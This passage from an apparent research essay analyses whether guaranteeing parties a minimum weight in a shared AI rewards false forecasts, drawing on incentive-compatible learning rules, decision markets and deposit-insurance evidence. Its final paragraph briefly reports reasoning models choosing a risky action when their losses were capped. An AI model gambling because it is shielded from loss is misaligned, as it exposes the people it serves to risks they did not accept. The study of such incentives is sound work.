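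To remove the remaining temptation, the parties have to change the update itself. The standard tool is a proper scoring rule, which scores a stated probability against what happens in such a way that a forecaster expects the best score from reporting their true belief. One example is the quadratic rule. It charges a loss of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, where q is the stated probability. A forecaster who believes b expects to lose

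b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q² = (q − b)² + b(1 − b)

which is smallest when q equals b.

Some natural scores lack this property. The absolute rule gives a loss of 1 − q if the event happens and q if it doesn't, so the expected loss is linear in q and the best report is always 0 or 1. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* gives the example of one expert who believes the probability is 49% and another who is certain the event will happen. The first reports 0 and the second reports 1, which the algorithm treats as a tie even though their beliefs together clearly favour the event. According to the paper, the website FiveThirtyEight was then rating pollsters mainly by absolute error.

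A proper score is enough to make honest forecasts optimal if experts care about their raw weight, as that paper assumed, but not if they care about their share of the total. Multiplicative weights, the standard learning rule, multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − η × loss, where the step size η sets how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights. As under the bare rule, this rescaling rewards an expert for shifting its forecast towards outcomes that the others think unlikely.

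Freeman and colleagues removed the need to rescale. They borrowed a betting scheme in which each player stakes money on a forecast and receives more than the stake if the forecast beats the average, with the average weighted by the stakes. The payouts always add up to what the players put in. Their Weighted-Score Update (WSU) treats influence as the money:

new weight = weight × (1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss))

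If Bob's weight is w, his own loss lowers his new weight by ηw(1 − w) times that loss, and nothing else in the formula depends on his report. He therefore maximizes his expected weight by minimizing his expected loss. With a proper score, he does this by reporting truthfully, whatever Alice reports.

With η set to 0.5, the largest value Freeman and colleagues allow, the same disagreement now gives Bob an expected weight of 0.2008 if he reports honestly, 0.1990 if he reports 65%, and 0.1808 if he claims certainty. WSU also slows weight collapse because it puts only part of each weight at risk per round, which works as a kind of exposure cap. In the shipment example, Bob would have about 30% after ten rounds instead of 3.4%.

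A clipped floor would reward lying even under this rule. If Bob is at a minimum of 0.1 and falsely claims that a 10% event is certain, WSU raises his weight to 0.136 if the event happens, and the clip keeps it at 0.1 if it doesn't. His expected weight rises to 0.1036, a far smaller gain than under the bare rule.

Adopting WSU may also cause the parties to miss mutual gains, as judged by their own beliefs, because Critch and Russell's theorem requires the weights to follow Bayes' rule and WSU moves them differently. The parties might reasonably accept this loss, since the theorem's guarantee assumes that the AI knows what they really believe.

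### A ring-fenced floor already in the literature

Freeman and colleagues also studied a harder setting in which the algorithm consults only one expert per round and never sees what the others would have said. Their version for this setting, WSU-UX, estimates losses by dividing the chosen expert's loss by the probability of having chosen that expert. When this probability is tiny the estimate is enormous, and one bad round could push a weight below zero. They therefore choose each expert with probability

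γ/K + (1 − γ) × weight

where γ is a small constant. This is a ring-fenced floor with f equal to γ/K. Freeman and colleagues added it for technical reasons, and observed that it leaves incentives intact because no expert can alter the uniform part. Their proof that WSU-UX is incentive-compatible is the closest thing in the literature to a proof that a minimum say need not reward lying.

Mixing in a uniform share doesn't stop a bad rule from rewarding lies, however. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* that it only weakens the incentives. If five parties are each guaranteed 10% of the weight, only half of the total responds to predictions, so a given change in v changes a party's weight by half as much. This halves the reward for both successful lies and careful forecasting.

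Researchers usually measure how well these rules learn by regret, the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero over time. After T rounds with K experts, the regret of WSU is at most 2√(T ln K). With five experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 254, or 0.025 per round, where the worst possible loss in a round is 1. No algorithm can achieve a better rate for general loss functions, even when the experts are honest.

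The bound for WSU-UX, 2(4T)^(2/3)(K ln K)^(1/3), is much weaker and allows regret of about 0.47 per round in the same example. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, proved that no tuning of WSU-UX can beat the T^(2/3) rate in the worst case. But Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, found that a small correction to the estimated losses reduces the regret to order √(KT log K). Keeping experts honest therefore adds little regret in this setting too, at least when experts care only about the next round.

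Freeman and colleagues tested their rules on forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest about American football. Each of two seasons had 267 games and more than 15,000 participants, of whom only 302 in the first season and 375 in the second predicted every game. The researchers ran each algorithm on the forecasts of random groups drawn from those who did. WSU did almost exactly as well as multiplicative weights, although both did worse than Hedge, a standard algorithm especially well suited to quadratic loss. WSU-UX was only slightly worse than its standard counterpart. But every algorithm received the same forecasts, from people who weren't competing for weight in it. The test therefore measures how much accuracy the honest rules lose, but doesn't show whether people would report honestly under them.

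### Parties that look further ahead

The proof for WSU covers only experts who want the highest expected weight in the next round. Freeman and colleagues show with a small example that the result can fail over two rounds. Two experts start with equal weights. The first believes the probability is 70% in round one and 60% in round two, while the second reports 40% and then 0%. The first expert's expected final weight is higher if it reports 69.9% instead of 70% in round one.

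The reason is the factor w(1 − w). The first expert expects to beat the second in round two, and gains most from that if its weight is then close to a half. Moving its first report slightly towards the second expert's makes their losses more similar, so its weight stays closer to a half. The gain is only about a millionth of the total weight, even with η at 0.5. Freeman and colleagues left open whether larger gains are possible in other cases.

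One response is to accept reports that are only approximately honest. Frongillo and colleagues proved that under some common learning algorithms, any report more than a small distance from an expert's belief is strictly worse for that expert than some other report, whatever the rivals do. This holds even for experts who care about all future rounds. The algorithms still achieve regret of order √T, measured against the experts' true beliefs.

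Another approach is to settle each prediction by a separate lottery. Without this, Frongillo and colleagues explain, a contest with a single winner would reward extreme claims. If an event has a 50% chance and three forecasters report 50%, 90% and 10%, the forecaster who says 50% is right but can never win, because one of the other two always comes closer to the outcome. They add that the winner of a 2017 machine-learning contest on college basketball admitted to skewing predictions.

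ELF-X, which Freeman and colleagues adapted from an earlier contest design, awards one point by lottery for each past event. An expert's chance of getting the point is (1 − own loss + average loss) ÷ K. The expert with the most points wins, and each expert's weight is their probability of winning. Each report affects only the lottery for its own event, so experts do best by reporting honestly, however far ahead they look. Freeman and colleagues could show only by simulation that the regret of ELF-X shrinks over time. On the football data, ELF-X did worse than WSU, especially with many experts. They recommend WSU in practice, even for experts who plan ahead, because the gains they found from lying are so small.

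Five years later, *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gave the first proof that exact honesty and no regret are compatible for non-myopic experts. Its mechanism assigns penalty points instead of prizes. For each past event, it picks one expert at random and gives that expert a penalty with probability ½ + ¼ × loss. The expert with the fewest penalties wins, and the mechanism reruns all the lotteries before each new round. With N experts and T rounds, its regret is of order √(TN) log T, compared with √(T log N) when experts are honest anyway. Ensuring honesty therefore adds more regret as the number of parties grows, and Komiyama and colleagues suspect that most of this increase is unavoidable.

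A second version of the mechanism, which consults one expert at a time, sets aside a random fraction ε of rounds to pick uniformly among all N experts. Each expert therefore has at least an ε/N chance of being chosen, whatever they report, and honesty is still exactly optimal. This extends the case for ring-fencing to parties that plan ahead.

These results rest on strong assumptions. Each expert must fix its beliefs about every round before the first one, and must regard the rounds as independent, including how well its rivals will do. Komiyama and colleagues show why honesty fails without independence. Suppose Bob thinks that if Alice's first forecast is badly wrong, her later ones will be too, and that he can win only in that case. He should then choose a first report that does well if she fails, instead of reporting what he believes overall. Parties to a shared AI would often think this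 way, since a forecaster with a faulty model of the world tends to keep making the same mistakes. They would also revise their beliefs as they went along.

### Parties with a stake in the decision

In all these models, forecasters are experts who want influence but don't care what the algorithm does with their advice, whereas the principals of a shared AI do. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a study of when people should delegate decisions to AI, notes that some guarantees of truthful reporting fail when the forecaster has a vested interest in the decision.

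Suppose the AI must choose between two plans. Alice's plan is worth 10 to her and nothing to Bob. Bob's plan is worth 100 to him if a certain event happens, and otherwise nothing to anyone. Bob has a weight of 0.2 and believes the event has a 30% chance. If he reports 30%, Alice's plan scores 0.8 × 10 = 8 and his scores 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the AI picks hers. If he reports 50%, his plan scores 10 and the AI picks it. Under WSU with η at 0.5, this lie lowers his expected weight by only 0.0032. If 0.1 of his weight is ring-fenced, the lie lowers it by even less, about 0.0018.

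A stake in the decision can also encourage honesty. The AI plans for each principal using that principal's stated beliefs, so if Bob falsely claims to be certain, it may prepare on his behalf for something that probably won't happen. This should make him more careful about events that affect him, but it gives him no reason to be truthful about those that don't, such as the colour of a cake.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scoring rules that keep experts truthful even when they care about the decision. A shared AI that could reward and penalize parties only by changing their weight would find it hard to use such rules, because a penalty has to outweigh what a party gains from the decision, and a party can't lose more weight than it has at stake. If Bob's v has fallen to zero and he has only his ring-fenced 0.1, he can get his plan chosen by reporting 95%,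 and the AI has no weight left to take from him if the event doesn't happen.

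## What does a protected party's bad record cost the others?

In the last example, Bob used his guaranteed weight to push his own plan through. He can also use it to block someone else's plan, which may harm the other parties more because the AI never learns whether he was right to block it.

### Plans that never happen

Suppose Bob's weight is at its floor of 0.1 and Alice's is 0.9. A plan would bring Alice 5 but carry a 1% risk of Bob losing 100. If Bob reports the risk honestly, the plan scores 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 0.01 × 100 = 4.4 and the AI carries it out. If he claims the loss is certain, the plan scores 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5 and the AI drops it. Any stated risk above 45% would also make the AI drop it.

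At these weights, the AI gives up 1 unit of Alice's utility for every 9 that Bob claims to save. Any floor above 4.8% would let him block this plan. Bob may be sincerely afraid, but he also has a motive to lie, because dropping the plan spares him an average loss of 1, while Alice gives up 5.

Because the AI drops the plan, nobody learns whether the loss would have happened. Under Critch and Russell's rule, only what the AI observes can change a weight. Bob's claim concerned an action the AI didn't take, so it can't lower his weight, with or without a floor. The floor does preserve his power to block, because without it his bad predictions about other things would sooner or later have reduced his weight below 4.8%.

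False promises are easier to catch than false alarms. If Bob gets a plan chosen by exaggerating its benefits, the AI carries it out and the result counts against him. So a party that wants to steer the AI by exaggerating does better to raise false alarms.

The same problem arises in decision markets, where forecasters predict the results of each available action and an organiser then picks one. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that a proper scoring rule can't evaluate forecasts about the rejected actions, so self-interested experts can manipulate the choice. The standard remedy is to choose partly at random. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters have reason to be truthful as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being chosen, and the organiser can still give the most promising actions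 a high probability. But the organiser must sometimes take an action that looks bad.

Random trials would do little to penalize a party whose weight is already at its floor. Suppose the AI carries out one in twenty of the plans that Bob blocks. In 99 trials out of 100, no loss follows, the update cuts his weight to zero, and a clipped floor immediately restores it to 0.1. Under a ring-fenced floor, he would lose his contested weight in the first such trial and nothing in later ones. Penalties for false alarms would have to take something other than weight, such as a bond. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* also points out that early work on decision markets assumed forecasters have no stake in the choice. If the feared loss is irreversible, the parties may reasonably refuse to run trials.

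Some alarms are true, but with a weight of 0.1%, Bob couldn't stop the plan even if the loss of 100 were certain. Suppose he raises the same alarm about every plan of this kind. When the alarm is true, the loss is certain, and otherwise it has a 1% chance. If we count both parties' utilities equally, blocking all the plans is better than allowing them all once about 4% of the alarms are true. If we give Bob's utility a weight of 0.1 and the other party's 0.9, the threshold is 44%. If the parties joined as equals, the fairness argument for a floor supports using the 4% threshold.

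### Worse forecasts

Some designs also pool the parties' predictions into a single forecast by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. A protected party with a bad record then makes that forecast worse for everyone.

The usual measure is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. If Bob has a weight of e and gives zero probability to what happens, the pooled probability is 1 − e times Alice's. The pooled log loss is then higher than Alice's by −ln(1 − e), or about 0.105 with a floor of 0.1. This is the most Bob can add in one round, but he can add it in every round, for a total of about 105 over a thousand rounds.

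Without a floor, the total extra loss compared with the best forecaster never exceeds −ln(that forecaster's starting weight), however many rounds there are. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) gives the short proof, which is that the pooled probability of the whole series of outcomes is at least the best forecaster's probability for that series multiplied by that forecaster's starting weight. For two parties who start with equal weights, the limit is 0.69. With a floor of 0.1, Bob can cause a larger loss than that in seven rounds.

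How much he harms the pooled forecast depends mostly on how confident he is. His shipment forecasts were poor but moderate, giving 40% when the true probability was 80%. At a weight of 0.1, such forecasts add only about 0.005 per round to the pool's loss on average. Calling a 10% event certain adds about 0.031. Because a clipped floor rewards certainty, it encourages the kind of error that harms a pooled forecast most.

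The effect is worst for rare dangers, because the pooled probability of anything Bob calls certain can't fall below 10%. If Alice correctly puts a risk at 1% and Bob calls it certain, the pooled figure is 10.9%. If a plan is worth 5 to each of them but carries that risk of each losing 100, it is a good plan, but the pooled figure makes it look like a bad one.

Critch and Russell's design avoids this because it doesn't pool beliefs. The AI uses Bob's beliefs only to work out what is good for Bob, so his mistakes don't distort its estimate of what is good for Alice. But Alice still loses out when the AI takes precautions on Bob's behalf. Suppose protecting Bob's property from a storm makes Alice worse off by 1 and saves Bob 20 if the storm comes. The true chance is 1%, but Bob says the storm is certain. Bob has his minimum weight of 0.1 and Alice has 0.9, so the AI compares 0.1 × 20 = 2 with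 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and takes the precaution, although it is worth only 0.2 to Bob on average. Unlike the blocked plan, this claim is tested, since everyone can see that no storm came. But Bob's weight can't fall any further, so the AI will do the same the next time he says a storm is certain.

### Weight taken from accurate parties

Since the weights sum to 1, guarantees also limit how much weight any one party can earn. If each of five parties has a floor of 0.1, a party that has always been right can't have more than 0.6.

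When a clipped floor tops up one party's weight, the others lose weight in proportion to what they have, so the party with the most, usually the best forecaster, loses the most. The others also lose weight when Bob gets lucky. If he falsely claims that a 10% event is certain and it happens, his weight jumps from 0.1 to 0.526. If Alice had 0.6 and a third party, Carol, had 0.3, and both gave the true probability, Alice falls to 0.316 and Carol to 0.158. Bob now has the majority instead of Alice, and he keeps the weight he gained until they next disagree.

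Economists have studied a similar kind of protection in financial markets. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that traders with wrong beliefs lose their money to better-informed traders and so cease to matter, much as in weight collapse. Later work proved a version of this for complete markets, where people can trade on every outcome and pledge all their future income. Cao (2018), in *Speculation and Financial Wealth Distribution Under Belief Heterogeneity*, studies markets where traders can't pledge their future wages. A trader who loses a bet can then default, lose only the collateral, and start again with the next wages, so every trader survives, however wrong their beliefs.

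Some traders with wrong beliefs even prosper. The model in Cao's 2014 draft has one asset in fixed supply, and nobody can sell it short to bet that its price will fall. Traders live forever, never learn from their mistakes and always have some income from outside the market. In the main example, the asset pays a high dividend half the time, but a small group of optimists think it does so 90% of the time. When nobody can borrow, the optimists put off consumption to buy more of the asset, which drives up its price, and they end up owning most of it. When they can borrow against the asset, they bet more heavily, lose more in bad times and usually have little financial wealth left. Strict limits on borrowing therefore protect the people who are wrong. They also make the asset's return more volatile, with a long-run standard deviation of 7.1% when nobody can borrow and 2.6% with full borrowing.

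The optimists' success depends on their wages. Cao shows that if nobody has outside income, traders with logarithmic utility who can't borrow keep the shares of the asset they started with. If they can borrow, and each period has only two possible outcomes, traders with wrong beliefs lose everything to those with correct ones. Even with wages, the optimists prosper only in the sense of owning more, and they do this by consuming less, possibly much less than they earn.

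In a shared AI, a floor plays the role of the wages. Survival carries over directly, but the route to prosperity doesn't, because Bob can't save up weight by using less of it and there is no asset price for him to push up. His gains under a clipped floor come from the free option instead. The side effect of restricting bets probably does carry over. An update that moves weight slowly also protects inaccurate parties, as WSU did in the shipment example.

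### Faster recovery when the world changes

But a floor also speeds up recovery when conditions change, as the shipment example showed. The time Bob needs to return to equal weight is proportional to the logarithm of the odds against him. At a floor of 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1 and their logarithm is 2.2. At a weight of 10⁻⁹, they are about a billion to 1 and their logarithm is 20.7, so recovery from the floor is about nine times faster, however quickly the evidence comes in. If only 40% of shipments now arrive on time, Bob needs about six rounds from 0.1 and about 54 from 10⁻⁹. Under the bare rule, he would have fallen to 10⁻⁹ after about 62 rounds of the old conditions.

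For pooled forecasts, Herbster and Warmuth's bound for fixed share, which Koolen and de Rooij prove again in a slightly looser form, puts both sides of the trade-off into one formula. Suppose that fixed share guarantees each of two parties a weight of e, and that the best forecaster changes s times in T rounds. Compared with somebody who always knew whom to follow, the AI's total extra log loss is at most

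ln 2 + s × ln(1/e) + (T − 1 − s) × ln(1/(1 − e))

The middle term is the cost of the changes: a new leader may have to start from the minimum, and the higher the minimum, the less this costs. The last term is the cost of the floor in all the other rounds, when the leader can't have more than 1 − e. This is the same −ln(1 − e) that Bob's certain and wrong claims add. Over 1,000 rounds the formula gives these limits:

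| Changes of leader | Floor of 0.1 | Floor of 0.01 | Floor of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 15 | 9 |
| 10 | 128 | 57 | 71 |
| 100 | 326 | 470 | 692 |

The limit is lowest when the floor equals the share of rounds in which the leader changes. For forecasting alone, a floor of 10% makes sense if the best forecaster changes about every ten rounds, which few groups of states or companies would expect. But even a badly chosen floor can be better than none. If shipments follow Alice's beliefs for 500 rounds and then Bob's for the next 500, the bare rule has an extra loss of roughly 165, well above all three limits for a single change.

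The similar bound for clipping from Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also adds one term for each change of leader and another for each round. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) restates the bound for fixed share when its rate suits the problem. For losses such as log loss, the extra loss is of order m log(KT), with K forecasters and m changes, so it grows very slowly with the number of rounds T. Koolen and de Rooij warn that with the wrong rate, it can grow in proportion to T.

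A ring-fenced floor doesn't speed up recovery. Bob always keeps his 0.1, but the bare rule still governs the contested part. His share of that part can fall to 10⁻⁹, and it then takes the full 54 rounds to return to a half. Alice also doesn't gain from a quick recovery if the AI follows Critch and Russell in not pooling beliefs, because Bob's better forecasts then help the AI to serve Bob, and his extra weight reduces hers.

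### Fewer bad bets

*A case for incomplete markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2018) makes a different argument for protection, one that doesn't depend on anyone's forecasts improving. It starts from the problem of spurious unanimity, as in Alice and Bob's bet, which both wanted only because they disagreed about the cake's colour.

The 2015 working paper by the same economists proves that when traders disagree, an allocation that leaves each of them something and is optimal by their own beliefs can't be optimal by any single set of probabilities. It also proves that when traders are equally patient, an allocation that is optimal by the true probabilities never lets anyone's consumption shrink to nothing. Harsanyi's theorem similarly implies that the best policy for a shared AI, judged by any single set of beliefs, keeps the weights constant and so rules out weight collapse.

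Blume and colleagues simulated two traders to see how much this matters. Each trader's income is either 1/3 or 2/3, with a 50% chance of each, and the two incomes always add up to 1. One trader knows these odds, and the other thinks their own income has a 55% chance of being low. We can express each trader's welfare as the steady income that would be equally good.

| Market | Accurate trader | Inaccurate trader |
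|---|---|---|
| Bets on everything | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Saving and borrowing only | 0.499 | at least 0.497 |

Limiting the bets leaves the accurate trader about 3% worse off and the inaccurate one about 6% better off. The inaccurate trader's average consumption falls slowly, from 0.493 to 0.432 over 100 periods, and the trader blames the losses on bad luck and expects to recover.

Blume and colleagues judge each market by how badly the worse-off trader could do if both traders' beliefs lay anywhere between 45% and 55%. A regulator can apply this standard without knowing the truth or who is wrong. Under it, free betting guarantees the equivalent of 0.468 and the restricted market 0.497. If the true probability can also vary over that range, the difference grows to 22% of consumption. Free betting does better when both traders' beliefs are within one percentage point of the truth, because the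 traders then have little to bet about and can insure each other more fully.

A worst-case standard favours protection. If we ask instead whether both traders gain, the test is inconclusive for more than half of the possible pairs of beliefs, because one trader gains and the other loses. In a simpler example from the working paper, two traders bet on which of two outcomes will happen, and each thinks a different one has a 60% chance. Sharing equally is better for both than betting only if the true chance of each outcome is between about 45% and 55%. Outside that range, one trader is accurate enough to profit from the bet. Alice can therefore accept Blume and colleagues' argument and still object to a floor, if she has good reason to think she is the accurate one.

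The argument also supports a ring-fenced floor much more strongly than a clipped one. Blume and colleagues find that the best borrowing limit in their example is 36% of a year's income, just above the 33% that traders who agreed on the true odds would borrow to even out their incomes. A limit like this stops people from making bets they can't pay for, whereas a clipped floor lets Bob make such a bet and then excuses him from the loss. Blume and colleagues say that leaving out incentive effects is the most important limitation of their analysis, and with a clipped floor those effects could easily outweigh the gain. A ring-fenced floor is closer to what they recommend, since Bob can bet only the contested part of his weight.

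Protecting a party's interests can justify a much higher floor than listening to its forecasts can. The parties could therefore use two sets of weights, one for how much each party's interests count and another for how much the AI trusts its predictions. Suppose Bob has a weight of 0.1 for his interests but only 0.001 for his predictions. If he claims that he is certain to lose 100 from Alice's plan, the AI puts the risk at 1.1%, the plan scores about 4.4 and it goes ahead. If the AI itself came to think the loss was more than 45% likely, the weight of 0.1 would still be enough to stop the plan. But the AI would no longer judge Bob's interests by his own beliefs, which was what made Critch and Russell's bargain attractive to him.

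## Do people and firms shielded from loss take bigger risks?

The calculations so far assume that Bob notices his free option and uses it. Real people may overlook such an option or have good reasons not to use it. Nobody has measured how parties behave under a guaranteed weight in a shared AI, so the evidence has to come from other settings. Most of it concerns banks with insured deposits. Forecasting contests, where a player can win a prize but has nothing to lose, are closer to stating a probability, but there is much less data on them. There are also a few recent experiments with language models.

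### Insured banks in the farm states

Deposit insurance guarantees that savers get their money back if their bank fails. It can encourage risk because it gives the bank the put option described earlier and removes savers' reason to check whether their bank is sound.

Between 1907 and 1917, eight US states, most of them dependent on farming, passed laws to insure deposits. The Supreme Court ruled that national banks couldn't join, so insured state-chartered banks did business alongside uninsured banks, under the same laws and in the same local economy. Calomiris and Jaremski (2016), in *Stealing Deposits*, used this to isolate the effect of insurance. They collected 65,730 balance-sheet records from 1900 to 1920, covering 9,027 state banks and 1,925 national banks in three insured states and five uninsured ones nearby. They compared changes at insured banks with changes at national banks in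 the same states and at uninsured state banks.

| Measure | Extra change at insured banks | Change at national banks in the same states |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits | +30.8% | −13.8% |
| Loans | +24.9% | −6.5% |
| Cash as a share of assets | −3.5 points | +4.2 points |
| Capital as a share of assets | −2.6 points | +2.1 points |

State banks in Kansas had capital equal to 22% to 25% of their assets in 1908, so a fall of 2.6 percentage points would have removed about a tenth of their buffer against losses.

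The timing also points to insurance as the cause. Nebraska and South Dakota both passed insurance laws in 1909, but these took effect only after further laws in 1911 and 1916 respectively. Deposits shifted sharply towards their state banks only once the schemes were running. Savers also largely stopped checking whether insured banks were safe. At uninsured banks, deposits grew more slowly when a bank had lent out more of its assets or had foreclosed on more property, and faster when it had more capital. At insured banks, these links almost disappeared.

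The extra risk that insured banks took depended on their opportunities for risky bets. Crop prices nearly doubled during the First World War, and insured banks took the most risk in counties whose crops had gained the most. Calomiris and Jaremski attribute between a third and two thirds of the effects to these local differences in crop prices. They warn that a guarantee can look cheap while its beneficiaries have few risky opportunities. That warning applies strongly to a shared AI, because every round gives Bob a new event to make claims about, while an insured bank had to wait for a wheat boom.

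When crop prices fell after 1920, all eight schemes failed, and depositors lost money in every state but Texas. Sound banks had already been leaving because they had to help pay for other banks' failures. A state bank could leave by taking a national charter, and after the collapse began, the ratio of converting banks to remaining ones was almost eight times that in neighbouring states. Kansas let state banks opt out without changing charter. Banks that opted out had more capital than those that joined, and the gap grew from about 2.7 points in 1908 to 4 points in 1920. Insurance also affected risk somewhat less in Kansas than in states where membership was compulsory.

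This precedent is a reason to doubt that a floor keeps the parties together. The floor gives Bob a reason to stay, but every top-up takes influence from the accurate parties, who may be the ones most able to manage alone.

### Evidence from other countries

Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache (1999), in *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997. They found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking systems less stable, especially where it covered more, where a government ran it and where institutions were weak. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt (2024), reviewing the field in *Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline*, report that by this estimate, countries that insured deposits up to four times their GDP per person were five times as likely to suffer a banking crisis as countries that insured less than their GDP per person.

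Comparing countries with and without deposit insurance can exaggerate the harm it does, because governments often adopt it when their banks are already in trouble. Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache tried to correct for this by using adoption in neighbouring countries to predict adoption at home. Calomiris and Jaremski doubt that such corrections always work, so they preferred to compare banks in the same place.

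The review also describes several studies of changes in guarantees. After the United States raised its deposit insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000 per account in 2008, the banks whose coverage grew most put more money into risky commercial property loans. Credit unions also made riskier loans after the change, which is relevant to states because neither seeks profit. In Germany, a lawsuit removed the government guarantee for savings banks in 2001, and those banks cut off credit to their riskiest borrowers. But an older study found no increase in risk when US credit unions first got insurance, and another recent one found that generous insurance led to more lending, without clear evidence of more frequent or severe crises.

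Some newer work finds the opposite. In *Deposit Insurance and Banking Sector Stability*, Kgari, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied 31 African countries with deposit insurance between 2000 and 2021. To separate cause from effect, they used pressure from regional monetary unions and international bodies, which led countries to adopt insurance for reasons unrelated to the state of their own banks. More generous coverage made banking systems more stable. Profits fluctuated less, and banks lent less to the private sector, which Kgari and colleagues interpret as caution. Axios' *Deposit insurance isn’t the moral hazard you think it is* (2023) reports a similar result from the sociologists Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung, who found that larger government backstops were associated with less dangerous risk-taking.

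The African result is hard to reconcile with Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache's, since many of these countries have weak institutions, where insurance should have done the most harm. The level of coverage may explain part of the difference. According to Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt, insurance covers less than 10% of bank liabilities in low-income countries and over 40% in richer ones. When so little is insured, slightly more coverage may prevent panics without giving banks much to exploit. But setting a clipped floor low wouldn't make it safe, because even a tiny floor lets a party that has fallen to it gain by claiming false certainty.

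### What the guarantee buys

Governments insure deposits mainly to prevent bank runs. A bank lends money for years but must repay depositors whenever they ask. If savers expect others to withdraw, each does best to withdraw first, so even a sound bank can fail because people fear that it will. A trusted guarantee removes the reason to run. In Diamond and Dybvig's classic 1983 model, the guarantee costs nothing because nobody runs and the insurer never has to pay. But that model assumes that banks hold only safe assets, which leaves no room for moral hazard. Depositors do respond to this protection. When a Danish reform limited coverage, deposits above the new limit fell by half.

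*How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu, 2013) covers 4,109 publicly traded banks in 96 countries. Banks in countries with generous safety nets were riskier from 2004 to 2006, but banks in countries with deposit insurance were safer during the crisis of 2007 to 2009. Over the whole period, the increase in risk was greater than the reduction.

A floor has a similar benefit if it stops a party from leaving after a few bad rounds. This benefit is probably smaller, though, because fear alone can make a bank fail but can't reduce a party's weight. If Bob's weight falls, the other parties gain weight, so they have no reason to leave with him.

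Good supervision and pricing both reduce the harm, but a plain clipped floor has neither a supervisor nor a premium. Anginer and colleagues found that insurance did less damage where regulators had more power to intervene, for instance by replacing a bank's managers. *Insurance pricing distortions and moral hazard* uses a change in insurance premiums that reached different US banks at different times. It reports that banks with more to gain from a safer rating were more likely to become or remain safe than similar banks with less to gain.

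### Banks that are close to failure

A bank near failure is the closest match for a party at its minimum, because it has the least left to lose. The earlier finding that such banks in the United States reduced their risk comes from two periods, 1985 to 1994 and 2005 to 2014. Both include a financial crisis, and the rules differed between them. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020), in *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?*, report that the banks also cut their borrowing relative to capital. They conclude that moral hazard doesn't dominate these banks' behaviour on average, though some may still gamble.

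This is the strongest evidence against expecting Bob to claim certainty. But Ben-David and colleagues list regulation, managers' own incentives and charter value (what a bank's licence and customer relationships are worth if it survives) as what held the banks back. Bob has no regulator and, with his place guaranteed, no equivalent of a licence to lose. The finding shows that other pressures can outweigh the temptation to take bigger risks, but most of those pressures are absent under a plain floor.

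### Contests with a single prize

Forecasting contests usually rank players by a proper score but reward only the best, which gives players a reason to make extreme claims. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) model a forecaster who cares about both the score and beating a rival. They show that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate probabilities towards zero or one.

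Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which two forecasters compete for a prize by predicting one event. The first believes the event has an 80% chance, and the second reports 90%. If the first forecaster reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they report 95%, they win if it does happen, which they think has an 80% chance. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can make honesty strictly the best strategy.

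A clipped floor would push the first forecaster the other way, toward claiming the opposite of what he believes. Suppose Bob's weight is at a floor of 0.1, he believes the event is 80% likely, and Alice has reported 90%. His expected weight is 0.116 if he reports honestly, 0.108 if he claims the event is certain, and 0.185 if he claims it is impossible. A contest gives the same prize for every win, so a player backs the more likely outcome. Under the bare rule, a surprising win earns more weight, and the floor limits the losses between such wins. Evidence that people exaggerate in contests therefore supports the general worry about floors, but it doesn't show how willing people are to claim the opposite of what they believe.

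Some players admit to gaming forecasting contests. Andrew Landgraf, who won the 2017 basketball contest, built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 contest, who structured their answers to "maximize my probability of winning" rather than to get each answer right. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a first-hand account of the reverse, in which a player leading a tournament with a few games left switched to much more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. We would expect strategic players to take more risk when they have little to lose and less when they are ahead.

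Measurements of exaggeration are much harder to find than players' admissions of it. These accounts don't show how much the average player exaggerates a forecast, and two of the three come from winners. Luck also makes it difficult to infer exaggeration from the rankings. The calculations in *Who has the best probabilities?* attribute only a tiny part of the differences between scores in its tournament to skill.

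Exaggeration isn't always harmful to whoever uses the forecasts. Lichtendahl and Winkler show how a decision-maker can adjust competitive forecasters' reports to allow for it. According to Witkowski and colleagues, Lichtendahl and others later found a model in which averaging gamed forecasts gives a more accurate result than averaging honest ones. But such corrections rely on reports that still vary with beliefs, and a party whose influence is clipped at the guaranteed minimum may submit reports that don't.

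### Language models with limited losses

If principals let AI models do their forecasting, evidence about people may matter less than evidence about models. No published experiment seems to have given a language model a guaranteed weight and let it compete for more. In the closest experiment, Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave reasoning models a three-round version of the limited-budget problem described earlier, in which an agent can't lose more than it has. Every model chose the risky action when it had enough computation to think the problem through, and the safe one when the prompt told it to limit its reasoning.

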